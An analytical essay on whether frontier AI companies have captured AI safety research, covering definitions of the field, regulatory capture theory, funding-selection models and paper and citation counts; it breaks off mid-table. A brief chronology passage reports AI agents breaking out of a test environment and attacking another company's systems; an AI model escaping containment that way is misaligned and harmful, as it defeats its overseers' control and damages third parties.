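# Whether Industry Has Captured AI Safety Research, and What This Means for Technology Criticism

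## What the capture claim says

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, often with a focus on advanced systems and catastrophic risk. Much of it is done at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop the most capable models, or at organisations close to them. Some scholars and journalists say that these companies have captured the field, meaning that they have shaped it so that its output serves the industry it studies. Others reply that AI safety is older than the companies, gets most of its money from other sources and often works against them.

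Many of those who make the charge work in technology criticism, the scholarship and journalism that examines whose interests a technology serves and whether anyone should build or use it. Others work in AI ethics, which studies present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour, and often criticises AI companies. Those who make the charge and those who dispute it often argue about different claims, because "AI safety" and "capture" each have several meanings. Depending on which meanings are used, the claim ranges from nearly trivial to close to a conspiracy theory.

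### What counts as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of the field. They defend the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes research on biased algorithms and privacy breaches as well as research on human extinction. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophes from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies safety engineering techniques, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. That would exclude proposals to license large models and philosophical arguments about why a machine might seek power.

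Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers endorse the first conception but work by the second. One of their examples is the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then says it is particularly concerned with existential risk. They want researchers to follow the wide definition in practice because how a field is defined affects who collaborates with whom, which projects get priority and whom governments treat as experts. Even the wide definition leaves out much of technology criticism because, as they note, questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction.

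In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) examine how the meaning of "safety" has broadened. They start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial electronics, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The term has since spread to milder harms, such as damage to users' emotional wellbeing, and to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk. On this account, people who worry about extinction are also using the word in a newer sense.

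The meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the first institute devoted to AI safety, complained to Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that researchers on AI bias were scornful of extinction risk and were now stretching the term used by people who work to prevent it. Lawmakers use both meanings. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts an approach built on independent audits and on harms such as discrimination with California's bill SB 1047, which focused mainly on mass casualties and very large financial damage.

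Whether a company's safety research looks captured depends partly on which conception the reader holds. Suppose its safety team publishes a great deal on rogue AI and almost nothing on surveillance. A reader with the Catastrophic Conception will think the team is doing its job, while a reader with the Safety Conception will notice the gap and may well wonder who wanted surveillance left out.

### A short chronology

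*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) gives a sympathetic history of the part of the field that deals with existential risk. It begins with twentieth-century speculation, especially the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Organised work started in 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute first aimed to build a safe advanced AI, later turned to the dangers of such systems, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into a paperclip factory to achieve its goal. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject a wide audience.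 Most academics stayed away, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that until quite recently they dismissed the whole enterprise as fringe.

The companies joined a conversation that was already under way. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, and a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of these founders had warned about advanced AI before starting their companies. The companies soon influenced the field in turn. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei, then at Google and now head of Anthropic, with helping to set the field's early technical agenda. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes AI safety as a field without its own conference, whose researchers met at workshops inside larger conferences and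 at talks hosted by safety-oriented laboratories. It names two such laboratories, a Berkeley research centre and OpenAI.

The field drew much of its money and many of its recruits from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and that adopted AI risk as a leading cause. Governments became involved later. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and set up a public institute to test models. The field is now large and varied. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a map of the field posted on the forum LessWrong, sorts about 115 organisations into seven types, one of which is industry. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the report of an international exchange that Singapore organised in May, lists participants from universities, a government safety institute and the technology company Huawei.

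The capture claim gained a new audience in the autumn of 2026, when the loudest warnings about AI began coming from the people selling it. Millar (2026) recounts the events in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. In early September, a researcher left Anthropic over safety, and within days Amodei called for slower progress, with support from Altman and Musk.

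### Where the critics come from

Technology criticism is older than AI safety and developed separately. The American historian Lewis Mumford argued from the 1930s on that large technical systems tend to concentrate authority, and that societies could choose smaller and more democratic ones. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, described in the 1950s a drive for efficiency that escapes the control of any person or class. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether artifacts have politics. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers had developed. It suited large growers, drove thousands of small ones out of the business and put many farm workers out of work. Winner saw this as part of a long-standing pattern in which public research, invention and private profit reinforced one another, rather than as a plot. Scholars in science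 and technology studies made such questions an academic discipline, closely examining how engineers and institutions determine what a technology will be. AI ethics drew on that work and on computer science. Dean and colleagues date growing concern about bias in data-driven systems to the fifteen years before 2021, and describe how a workshop on fair machine learning became FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

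The research behind the tomato harvester served an industry even though nobody falsified a result or, as far as Winner could tell, meant to harm the people who lost out.

### Capture of regulators and capture of research

The word "capture" comes from the study of government agencies. In the standard definition, policy moves away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom 2013) sets out this definition and then criticizes it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the standard recent volume on the subject, give a stricter definition, in which this shift must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*).

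Researchers have already written about regulatory capture in AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, study how companies gain influence over rules for general-purpose AI in the United States. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, call the joint power of large AI companies and governments an emergency. The accusation against AI safety is that industry has captured a research field. This kind of capture affects the field's questions and findings, and it can happen without any official bending a rule.

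The two kinds of capture can reinforce each other. Baykurt (2024), in *Corporate Capture*, lists academic research beside lobbying and public relations among the tools that technology companies use to hold off government intervention. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a prominent policy paper that urged governments to regulate AI on the basis of evidence. Five of that policy paper's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had business affiliations that it did not disclose. But either kind of capture can occur alone. For example, a company can fund honest research and still lobby against the law that the research supports.

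Engstrom also describes "cultural" capture, a looser idea that applies more closely to research, in which an industry gets its regulators to think as it does. Some observers explain American financial deregulation this way. Engstrom objects that once capture means that some ideas win and others lose, it begins to look like the ordinary marketplace of ideas. Anyone who says that companies have captured a field through its ideas has to answer this objection.

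### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the capture claim is that companies created AI safety or direct it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), a blogger who has long been close to the field, lists the motives that critics attribute to these companies. According to the critics, companies talk about extinction to make their product sound powerful, to distract from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to help bring about laws that only a few large companies can satisfy. Alexander rejects all three explanations.

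The chronology counts against the strong version's claim that industry "created" the field, since the Singularity Institute is fifteen years older than OpenAI. Industry could still "direct" the field, because a company can take over a field it did not start. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups opposed to regulation have promoted the idea that AI safety is a front for Big Tech. Their involvement is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false, and Johnston grants that well-funded groups on the other side deserve scepticism too.

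The middle version of the claim, agenda capture, is that companies influence which questions researchers study, without anyone falsifying an answer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), for example, argues that corporate research concentrates on pre-deployment work, meaning the testing and adjustment of a model before release, and neglects post-deployment research on what happens to users and society afterwards. Even if every pre-deployment paper were correct, the overall picture could still be lopsided in the companies' favour. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) blames lax rules on disclosing industry money, which leave companies wide discretion to shape what academics study. It also says that manipulation is already well underway, but that claim is about research on information technology in general and cannot simply be applied to AI safety.

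The weak version is that the field depends on companies for money, models, computing power or jobs, whether or not this has changed its findings. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), by Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and prominent critic of the industry, argues that the dependence comes from the technology itself. The advances of the 2010s relied on data and computing power held by a handful of companies, so academics who wanted to study modern AI needed access to those resources.

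Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies the weak version to independent evaluators, which are outside organisations that test AI companies' models or check their safety claims. Twelve such organisations had published a letter asking companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman traces the signatories' ties to AI companies and to effective altruist charities, then borrows a standard from METR, one of the evaluators: whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less. The argument is about legitimacy, and Bak-Coleman does not try to show that any evaluation came out wrong.

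Criticism of this kind also comes from within or near effective altruism. Williams (2026) states the charge in the title of *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a community that ranked AI safety as a top cause, sent its people into AI companies as a result, and ended up in a trap nobody had planned.

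The weak version is the easiest of the three to believe and the least distinctive. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) makes much the same complaint about the main AI ethics conference. If dependence alone amounts to capture, companies have also captured a good part of the critics' field.

Scholars of regulation use "strong" and "weak" a little differently, to describe how much harm capture does. In Engstrom's summary, strong capture is so harmful that the public might do better with no regulation, while weak capture leaves regulation worse than it should be but still worth having. The remedies therefore range from abolishing an agency to adjusting its design. Similarly, if companies direct AI safety research, policymakers should discount what its researchers tell them. If the field merely depends on the companies, better disclosure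 and other sources of money might be enough.

### What each version has to show

A full capture claim has three parts. The companies must have an interest in how the research turns out. They must have a channel of influence, such as grants, access to models, jobs or a say over publication. And the research must differ from what the field would have produced without that influence.

Scholars' use of a letter from 1892 shows how easily people stop after the first two. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would see things more as the railroads did as it grew older. Generations of scholars have cited the letter as proof of capture. But *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that the letter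 records only what one interested observer expected, not what the commission went on to do.

The weak version need go no further than Olney's letter, and funding records, contracts and career histories are enough to establish it. The middle version needs all three parts, with output measured as the mix of questions that researchers in the field ask. The strong version needs all three plus evidence of intent: instructions, vetoes, or a plan that somebody carried out. Only the strong version clearly counts as "capture" under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, because an agenda can drift toward an industry's needs without the industry intending it.

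It is also hard to tell which findings would serve the companies' interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which gained by denying that their products were dangerous, while Alexander's cynics think AI companies gain by advertising danger. Both could be true if companies play up extinction and play down surveillance. But critics have to say beforehand which findings would suit the companies. Otherwise they could treat both alarming and reassuring research as proof of capture, and no result could count against the claim.

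The third part is the hardest, because nobody can observe the field that would have existed without the companies. Engstrom makes the same point about regulation, though there at least a rough standard exists. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests checking whether policy has strayed from the statutes a legislature has passed. AI safety has no statutes, and the closest equivalent is a definition of the field, which its members disagree about.

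Capture is also hard to show because rival explanations fit the same evidence. Over the past decade, AI safety research moved from abstract theory toward experiments on working models. A critic can say that companies steered it there, since they own the most advanced models. Burden et al. give a simpler explanation, that deep learning finally produced systems on which people could run experiments. Both explanations predict the same papers. Carpenter and Moss find this problem throughout the study of regulation, for instance in the claim that cotton dust rules stayed in place because they kept competitors out of the industry. Inertia or public support would explain the rules' survival equally well.

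Research that nobody did also leaves little trace. Young and colleagues write of the "silences" that ties to industry produce in the research record, but a study that was never done has no author to interview, and researchers in any field have good reason to pass over most of the questions they don't study. There is no field free of industry ties to use as a control, since companies fund and hire researchers in academic computer science and AI ethics too.

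That leaves indirect comparisons: researchers with company ties against those without, the same people before and after a grant or a job, and the results a company publishes against those it holds back. These can make capture look much more or less likely, but selection by funding complicates them. If a company funds only researchers whose methods or views already suit it, the money will change no one's mind, and a study that follows individuals over time will find no effect. The field will still shift toward what the company favors, because only the funded researchers can now hire students.

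## How a company could shape a field without dictating its findings

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor and two colleagues, is the place to start for a current account of how technology companies influence research about themselves. Most of its examples come from social media, so they show how companies can influence research but don't establish whether AI companies have done so in AI safety. Earlier critics described similar channels of influence by comparing technology companies with cigarette makers and the American military.

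### Tobacco and the Cold War

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies to tobacco companies. In 1954, as the public learned of studies linking smoking to lung cancer, cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguard public health. They also set up a research fund, which by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually picked the projects and refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The fund did pay for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

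Abdalla and Abdalla conclude from this history that tobacco companies had four motives for funding academics: to look responsible, to gain a say in universities' decisions, to influence what individual scientists studied, and to find sympathetic researchers they could promote. They then look for a match to each motive among technology companies. Their main data cover computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. If student funding and past jobs, including internships, are also counted, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

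Among the professors in the study who worked on AI in general, 48 of 83 (58%) had direct company funding, the same share as among the ethics researchers. Companies therefore seem to have funded AI research broadly at elite departments, including research on ethics. The ethics researchers still depended on company money, but these figures are poor evidence that companies singled out ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, and when the paper appeared, no lawsuit had done the same for this side of the technology industry. They also concede that it is much easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that an algorithm has damaged society. The comparison is weaker still for AI safety research on future systems, because cigarette makers had a fact to hide, their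 own research showing that smoking was harmful, while no company has a settled answer about machines that don't exist yet.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker compares the technology industry's influence over research to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. The military shaped what academics studied, and dissenters suffered for speaking out. Whittaker sees the technology industry silencing and sidelining its critics in much the same way. In one respect, the military is a closer parallel to AI companies than the tobacco industry is. Any scientist could buy a cigarette and test it, but the Cold War military controlled access to much of what outsiders might have wanted to examine, as AI companies do today. The military example also shows that an institution can do all this without a profit motive.

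### The channels

Grants are the most familiar channel of influence. A company that pays for research can choose the topic, and applicants can guess what it would like to read. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding influences research even when nobody means to manipulate anyone, because applicants whose idea of ethics differs from the funder's will adjust their proposals.

Grants can also mislead the public even when the research is sound. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola funded research on exercise and obesity. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, and critics of the programme didn't accuse the scientists of fraud or bad work. But people who learn about one cause of a problem have reason to put less of the blame on another. In the paper's example, someone who is sneezing and learns that the pollen count is high should think it less likely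 that they have a cold. Similarly, a rational reader of the exercise research could underestimate how much soft drinks contribute to obesity.

O'Connor and Freeborn's model doesn't fit very well with the charge, often made by critics of AI safety, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Soft drinks and lack of exercise are competing explanations for obesity, whereas rogue AI and surveillance are different harms. They may compete for money and attention, but evidence about one is no reason to doubt the other. The model would better fit research that blames AI harms on malicious users when the product's design also contributes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this pattern in social media, where companies funded or carried out studies that traced polarisation and misinformation to users' behaviour and paid less attention to platform design.

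A second channel is access to data and models. Social media platforms gave researchers a lot of data in the mid-2010s and later withdrew most of it. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete what they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Even generous access can bias results. Platforms typically require researchers to delete any post the platform has removed, so their studies undercount the worst material. The dataset Meta shared with outside academics through a programme called Social Science One lacked nearly half of the users whose political leanings were known, and several papers had come out before this was discovered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta had left them out on purpose.

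Controlling access also lets a company choose its collaborators. In Meta's joint study of the 2020 US election, two academics with existing ties to the company led the outside team, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The observer who oversaw the project called this "independence by permission". An AI company that lends outsiders an unreleased model can similarly decide who gets it, for how long, and which parts they may inspect. The company has less of this influence when researchers can answer their question with a model that anyone can download.

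Computing power, central to the dependence that Whittaker describes, influences research more impersonally. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities now struggle to examine, reproduce or contest the most advanced systems. If answering a research question means training a large model, the work will probably wait until a company takes an interest, even if nobody at a company has an opinion about the question. The gap in resources is very large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put Meta's research and development spending at $43.8 billion in 2024, against $267 million in US federal grants for research on misinformation over four years. The figures are not directly comparable, since most of Meta's budget goes on building products, but a small fraction of that budget would still exceed the federal grants.

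A company can change what researchers study by hiring them and assigning new work. Its influence starts before hiring if students learn the skills they expect it to want, and it can continue after researchers leave. Those who return to universities bring publications based on data that their rivals never had, and some become editors and reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that the field comes to share a company's preferences in methods and topics, though they don't accuse any of these researchers of misconduct.

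A company has the most direct control over what its scientists publish. They generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Facebook employees, for example, published a study reporting that hate speech fell after the platform banned several hateful organisations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and they doubt that the company's first attempt worked, but outsiders can't check.

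A company can exert subtler control through study design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast two papers from Meta. One, on the benefits of Facebook for wellbeing, counted a result as significant if the odds of seeing it by chance were below one in ten (a p-value below 0.1). The other, part of the election project, found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. That result had a raw p-value of 0.015, well within the first paper's limit, but correcting for testing many outcomes raised it to 0.076, and the paper treated it as not significant. The contrast is limited evidence of company control because the papers date from 2010 and 2024, social scientists became much stricter about statistics in between, and correcting for many tests is good practice.

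The last channel is self-censorship, which can happen without any action by the company, as long as people want something from it. A researcher who hopes for a job there may decide not to publish a critical paper. Another who depends on a platform's data may avoid publishing anything based on data gathered without the company's permission. This channel is the hardest to document. Abdalla and Abdalla discuss the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry and has said little about the ethical problems its funders cause. They add that the funders may not be the reason. Institutes keep quiet for many reasons, including their members' preference for working on mathematics.

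### Selection by funding

In every case described so far, someone's work shifts a little in a company's favor. Selection by funding can shape a field without any such shift, and *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains how. Its historical example is a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats came before most heart attacks, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the irregular heartbeats with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test such drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether a drug steadied the heartbeat, which takes days or weeks.

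Pharmaceutical companies funded research that used the quicker heartbeat measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after taking company money. Researchers who kept views like his published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and by the mid-1980s even scientists without industry funding were using the heartbeat measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased the risk of death. Estimates of the number of deaths they caused start in the tens of thousands.

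One could still suspect that the money had swayed the researchers without their noticing. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding pays for extra experiments but has no effect on the recipient's beliefs or methods. Twenty researchers compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no drug, which works 50% of the time. Each researcher tests whichever option looks better so far, shares the results with colleagues, and revises their beliefs by the standard rules of probability. But their methods differ, and some make the drug look more effective than others do. The company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, for instance anyone who would find that it works more than 48% of the time.

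Now and then a researcher leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies the method of an established researcher. The chance of copying a particular researcher is proportional to how many experiments that researcher runs. Company money therefore adds favourable results now and leads more newcomers to copy the methods that produce them. In the simulations, even modest funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made the problem worse. The company had no influence when everyone started with the same method, because it had no other methods to choose from.

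When the simulation included an independent public agency that funded the most productive researchers, the bias grew, because the company's money had already made the researchers it chose more productive. The community did much better if the agency ignored company-funded experiments when judging applicants. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) consider the more drastic remedy of handing out research money at random.

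A company can also leave the scientists alone and influence their audience. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model a propagandist who wants officials to believe that a new treatment is worse than the old one, when it is actually slightly better. Because results vary by chance, some honest studies will wrongly favor the old treatment, and the propagandist collects these and passes them on to the officials. In many runs of the model, the scientists converged on the truth while the officials became nearly certain of the opposite. The strategy worked best when the real difference between the treatments was small, the studies were small and each official listened to few scientists.

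The propagandist can also run experiments and publish only the convenient ones. Small studies are again best for this. Suppose the propagandist can pay to test a treatment on 1,000 patients, and the treatment works 55% of the time. One large study will almost certainly show that it beats 50%. A thousand studies of one patient each will include about 450 failures, and the propagandist can publish only those. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's real results is often the better strategy, since it costs less and is harder to detect. It also works well with selection by funding, which increases the supply of results worth passing on.

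### A worked example

To see how far selection can shift a field's findings, suppose ten research groups each run ten studies of whether a product causes a certain harm. Five groups use a method that finds the harm in 40% of studies, and the other five use one that finds it in 10%. Of the 100 studies, 25 find harm, 20 with the first method and 5 with the second.

Five groups use the second method, and a company then pays them to double their output. They now run 100 studies, of which 10 find harm. The other groups still run 50, of which 20 find harm. In total, 30 of the 150 studies (20%) find harm.

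Next, three of the groups that used the first method switch to the funded method and get the same support. (In Holman and Bruner's simulation, three groups would close instead, and newcomers trained by the busier groups would replace them.) Eight groups now run 160 studies and find harm in 16. The other two run 20 and find harm in 8. In total, 24 of 180 studies find harm, or 13%. That share has dropped by almost half, even though nobody has lied or held back a result.

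Sorting the studies by method still gives 40% and 10%, because only the mix of methods has changed. An official who just counts papers will think the evidence of harm has weakened. The official could be right, because these percentages don't show which method is more accurate. If the second one is, the company has improved the literature. In the heart-drug case, a trial that counted deaths eventually settled which method was better, but for many questions in AI safety no such trial is possible yet.

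The example also shows how a public funder can make things worse. Suppose the company has doubled the output of its five groups, no one has switched yet, and a government agency has money for 50 more studies. If the agency gives the money to the five most prolific groups, the share of studies that find harm falls from 20% to 17.5%. If it leaves out company-funded work when comparing the groups' output, all ten look equally productive, and dividing the money evenly raises the share to about 21%.

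### What medicine can compare

Medical researchers have checked whether studies' results vary with who paid for them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, as finding that research paid for by drug and device makers routinely reports higher effectiveness than other research. This comparison is possible because many trials test much the same thing, whether a treatment works, and because papers usually name the sponsor. Public registries also record trials when they begin, so others can notice when results are never reported.

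Few AI safety papers share a common result that can be compared. One paper measures how often a model deceives its users, another proposes a training method and a third argues for a law. Researchers without company ties may also lack access to the newest models, so any difference in their findings could be due to the models they studied. Disclosure of company funding is also patchy, at least in research on technology companies generally. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people whom Meta says it has funded, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's money. People and papers are different units, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant, but one would expect a thousand funded researchers to produce more than 472 papers.

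The nearest equivalent would be for company staff and outsiders to run the same safety test on the same model and compare their scores. That could be done, and it would help show whether working for the company affects the findings. But agenda capture concerns which questions get studied, so detecting it would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers choose to study.

Even a clear gap between the findings of funded and unfunded researchers would not show what caused it. In the worked example, after the company has paid for extra studies, funded groups find harm 10% of the time and unfunded groups 40% of the time. This looks like corruption, but the same gap existed before the company spent anything. To tell whether the money changed the findings, one would need to know what the funded researchers were finding before they received it.

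### Objections to the theory

Other institutions can shape a field in the same ways. Nothing in Holman and Bruner's simulation requires the funder to be a company. A foundation that fears a catastrophe can fund people who already fear it, a defence ministry can favour work it finds useful, and a university can promote whoever brings in the most grants. Philanthropists have supplied much of the money for AI safety, so selection by funding may well have shaped the field with industry playing a small part. Critics can reply that a company is a special case because it profits from the answer and controls the system under study. That is a good reason to worry more about company influence, but it doesn't show that companies have had more influence than anyone else.

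Rival funders can also check one another. O'Connor and Freeborn report that while the sugar industry was paying for research on dietary fat and heart disease, egg and dairy groups were paying for research on sugar and heart disease. Google once dismissed criticism from a watchdog group on the grounds that Oracle, a competitor, funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla find this ironic, since Google was accepting their premise that money affects research. Competition can keep a field from depending on a single funder, but it helps only with questions that some rival has a reason to ask. Two AI companies that compete fiercely for customers may both prefer that nobody look closely at their use of copyrighted books.

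Reputation is supposed to restrain researchers as well. *What, Me Worry?* (2021), also by Bennett Holman, compares two groups of scholars who study industry funding but barely acknowledge each other's work. Philosophers of science mostly think the funding corrupts inquiry, while scholars of research policy, many of them economists, mostly think it helps. The policy scholars find that academics who work with industry publish more, and in better journals, and that moderate involvement improves both their standing and their chances of winning public grants. Reputation suffers only when involvement is high enough that colleagues start to see someone as an industry researcher. But the policy scholars also found that academics with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials.

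These findings are less reassuring than they look. Holman points out that policy scholars judge research by the number of papers and the rank of the journals, and neither would reveal a bias in what the papers conclude. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the favoured method spreads through productivity and success with public funders. If industry money did nothing for a researcher's output or standing, selection by funding would hardly work. The penalty for heavy involvement is a real limit, but researchers can still be quite involved with industry before it applies.

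Researchers' own convictions are a better safeguard. Winkle took industry money and followed the evidence anyway. Many industry-funded scientists also held leading roles in the trial that exposed the heart drugs. Mohamed Abdalla, co-author of the tobacco comparison, had interned at Google and received support from the Vector Institute, whose silence the paper criticises. These cases show that money doesn't dictate what people conclude, which is consistent with the theory of selection. That theory assumes that researchers are sincere, and it is about which of them can afford to run the most experiments. The heart-drug scientists eventually corrected the error, but only after years of widespread prescribing.

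The most serious objection is that showing a mechanism is possible does not show that it operated. Weatherall and colleagues admit that modelling alone cannot establish what happened with tobacco, and they rely on historians who worked through the industry's documents. Holman and Bruner also rely on the history of the heart drugs, since the numbers in their simulation are illustrative and were not measured in a real field. AI safety would need its own historical record, and the theory is specific enough to predict what that record would show if companies had shaped the field this way. Researchers would hold their views before the money arrived and keep them afterward. Those whom companies favoured would publish more and train more students than their equally able colleagues. Over time their methods would become standard even among researchers whom no company pays, as the heartbeat measure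 did in cardiology.

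## What counts of papers and citations show

Published papers are the easiest part of that record to examine because anyone can count them. If companies have shaped AI safety, their interests might show in the topics they publish on and how often other researchers cite them. Several teams have counted both, though most studied AI research in general.

The study closest to the question is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project of the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit. They compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They recommend giving outside researchers more data on AI products in use. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and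 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the work.

### How the comparison works

Strauss and colleagues collected papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex held nothing by Anthropic, so the team also took papers and blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, for a total of 9,439 items on generative AI.

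To find the safety research, they searched for words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust". An OpenAI language model then read the titles and abstracts of the matching papers and removed about two thirds, leaving 1,178. The model also sorted the papers into eight categories, including alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and post-deployment risks. The definition of safety was broad, covering any work that reduces harm or makes models more reliable, before or after release.

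Many AI papers have dozens of authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities had 3,578.

The companies' papers received more citations than the universities' papers, 119,845 against 78,858 in total and 78 against 22 per paper. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. After allowing for a paper's topic, the team estimated that a company paper had about 4.5 times a university paper's odds of ranking among the most-cited 1%, so the companies' lead does not come only from working on popular topics.

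The company figures mostly reflect Google, which wrote 63% of the company papers and received 58% of the citations. Microsoft averaged 32 citations per paper, about the same as the University of Washington's 30. A single paper can also change the totals substantially. The dataset is missing the citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000, more than all of MIT's papers in the study combined. The companies' true lead is therefore probably larger than published.

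Alignment and testing made up most of the companies' safety output, and both grew quickly over the period. Their output on policy and post-deployment risks stayed low throughout. Strauss and colleagues also report that company research on ethics and bias has dwindled, and that only academics now pay the subject much attention. In their account, companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be settled before release. Academics more often treat it as a statistical pattern in what the model does, for example when it ranks job applicants or helps decide which patients need care first.

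### Testing the capture reading

Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' research priorities. This is agenda capture, the middle version of the capture claim, and their figures support it less firmly than they suggest in their summary.

Safety accounts for about 15% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The paper's main table lists 383 safety papers for companies and 795 for universities, above a row labelled "all generative AI" with 2,157 and 6,104. The second row must leave out the safety papers, because the four numbers add up to exactly 9,439, the total number of papers. The tables that split credit by authorship confirm this, since their totals also require adding the two rows. Each group's safety share is therefore its safety papers divided by the sum of both rows. Splitting credit by authorship widens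 the gap slightly.

So these companies devote a larger share of their published research to safety than the universities do. This is only weak evidence in the companies' favor, because the definition of alignment includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so research that mainly improves a product can count as safety research.

Only 4% of company papers deal with high-stakes topics such as medicine, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, compared with 6% of university papers. The paper calls the companies' share severe neglect. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 such papers in a little over five years, instead of 67. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but both groups mostly work on other topics.

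Converting the counts to rates shows where the gap comes from:

| Topic | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 14.8 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 14.8 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 10.1 | 9 | 5.9 |
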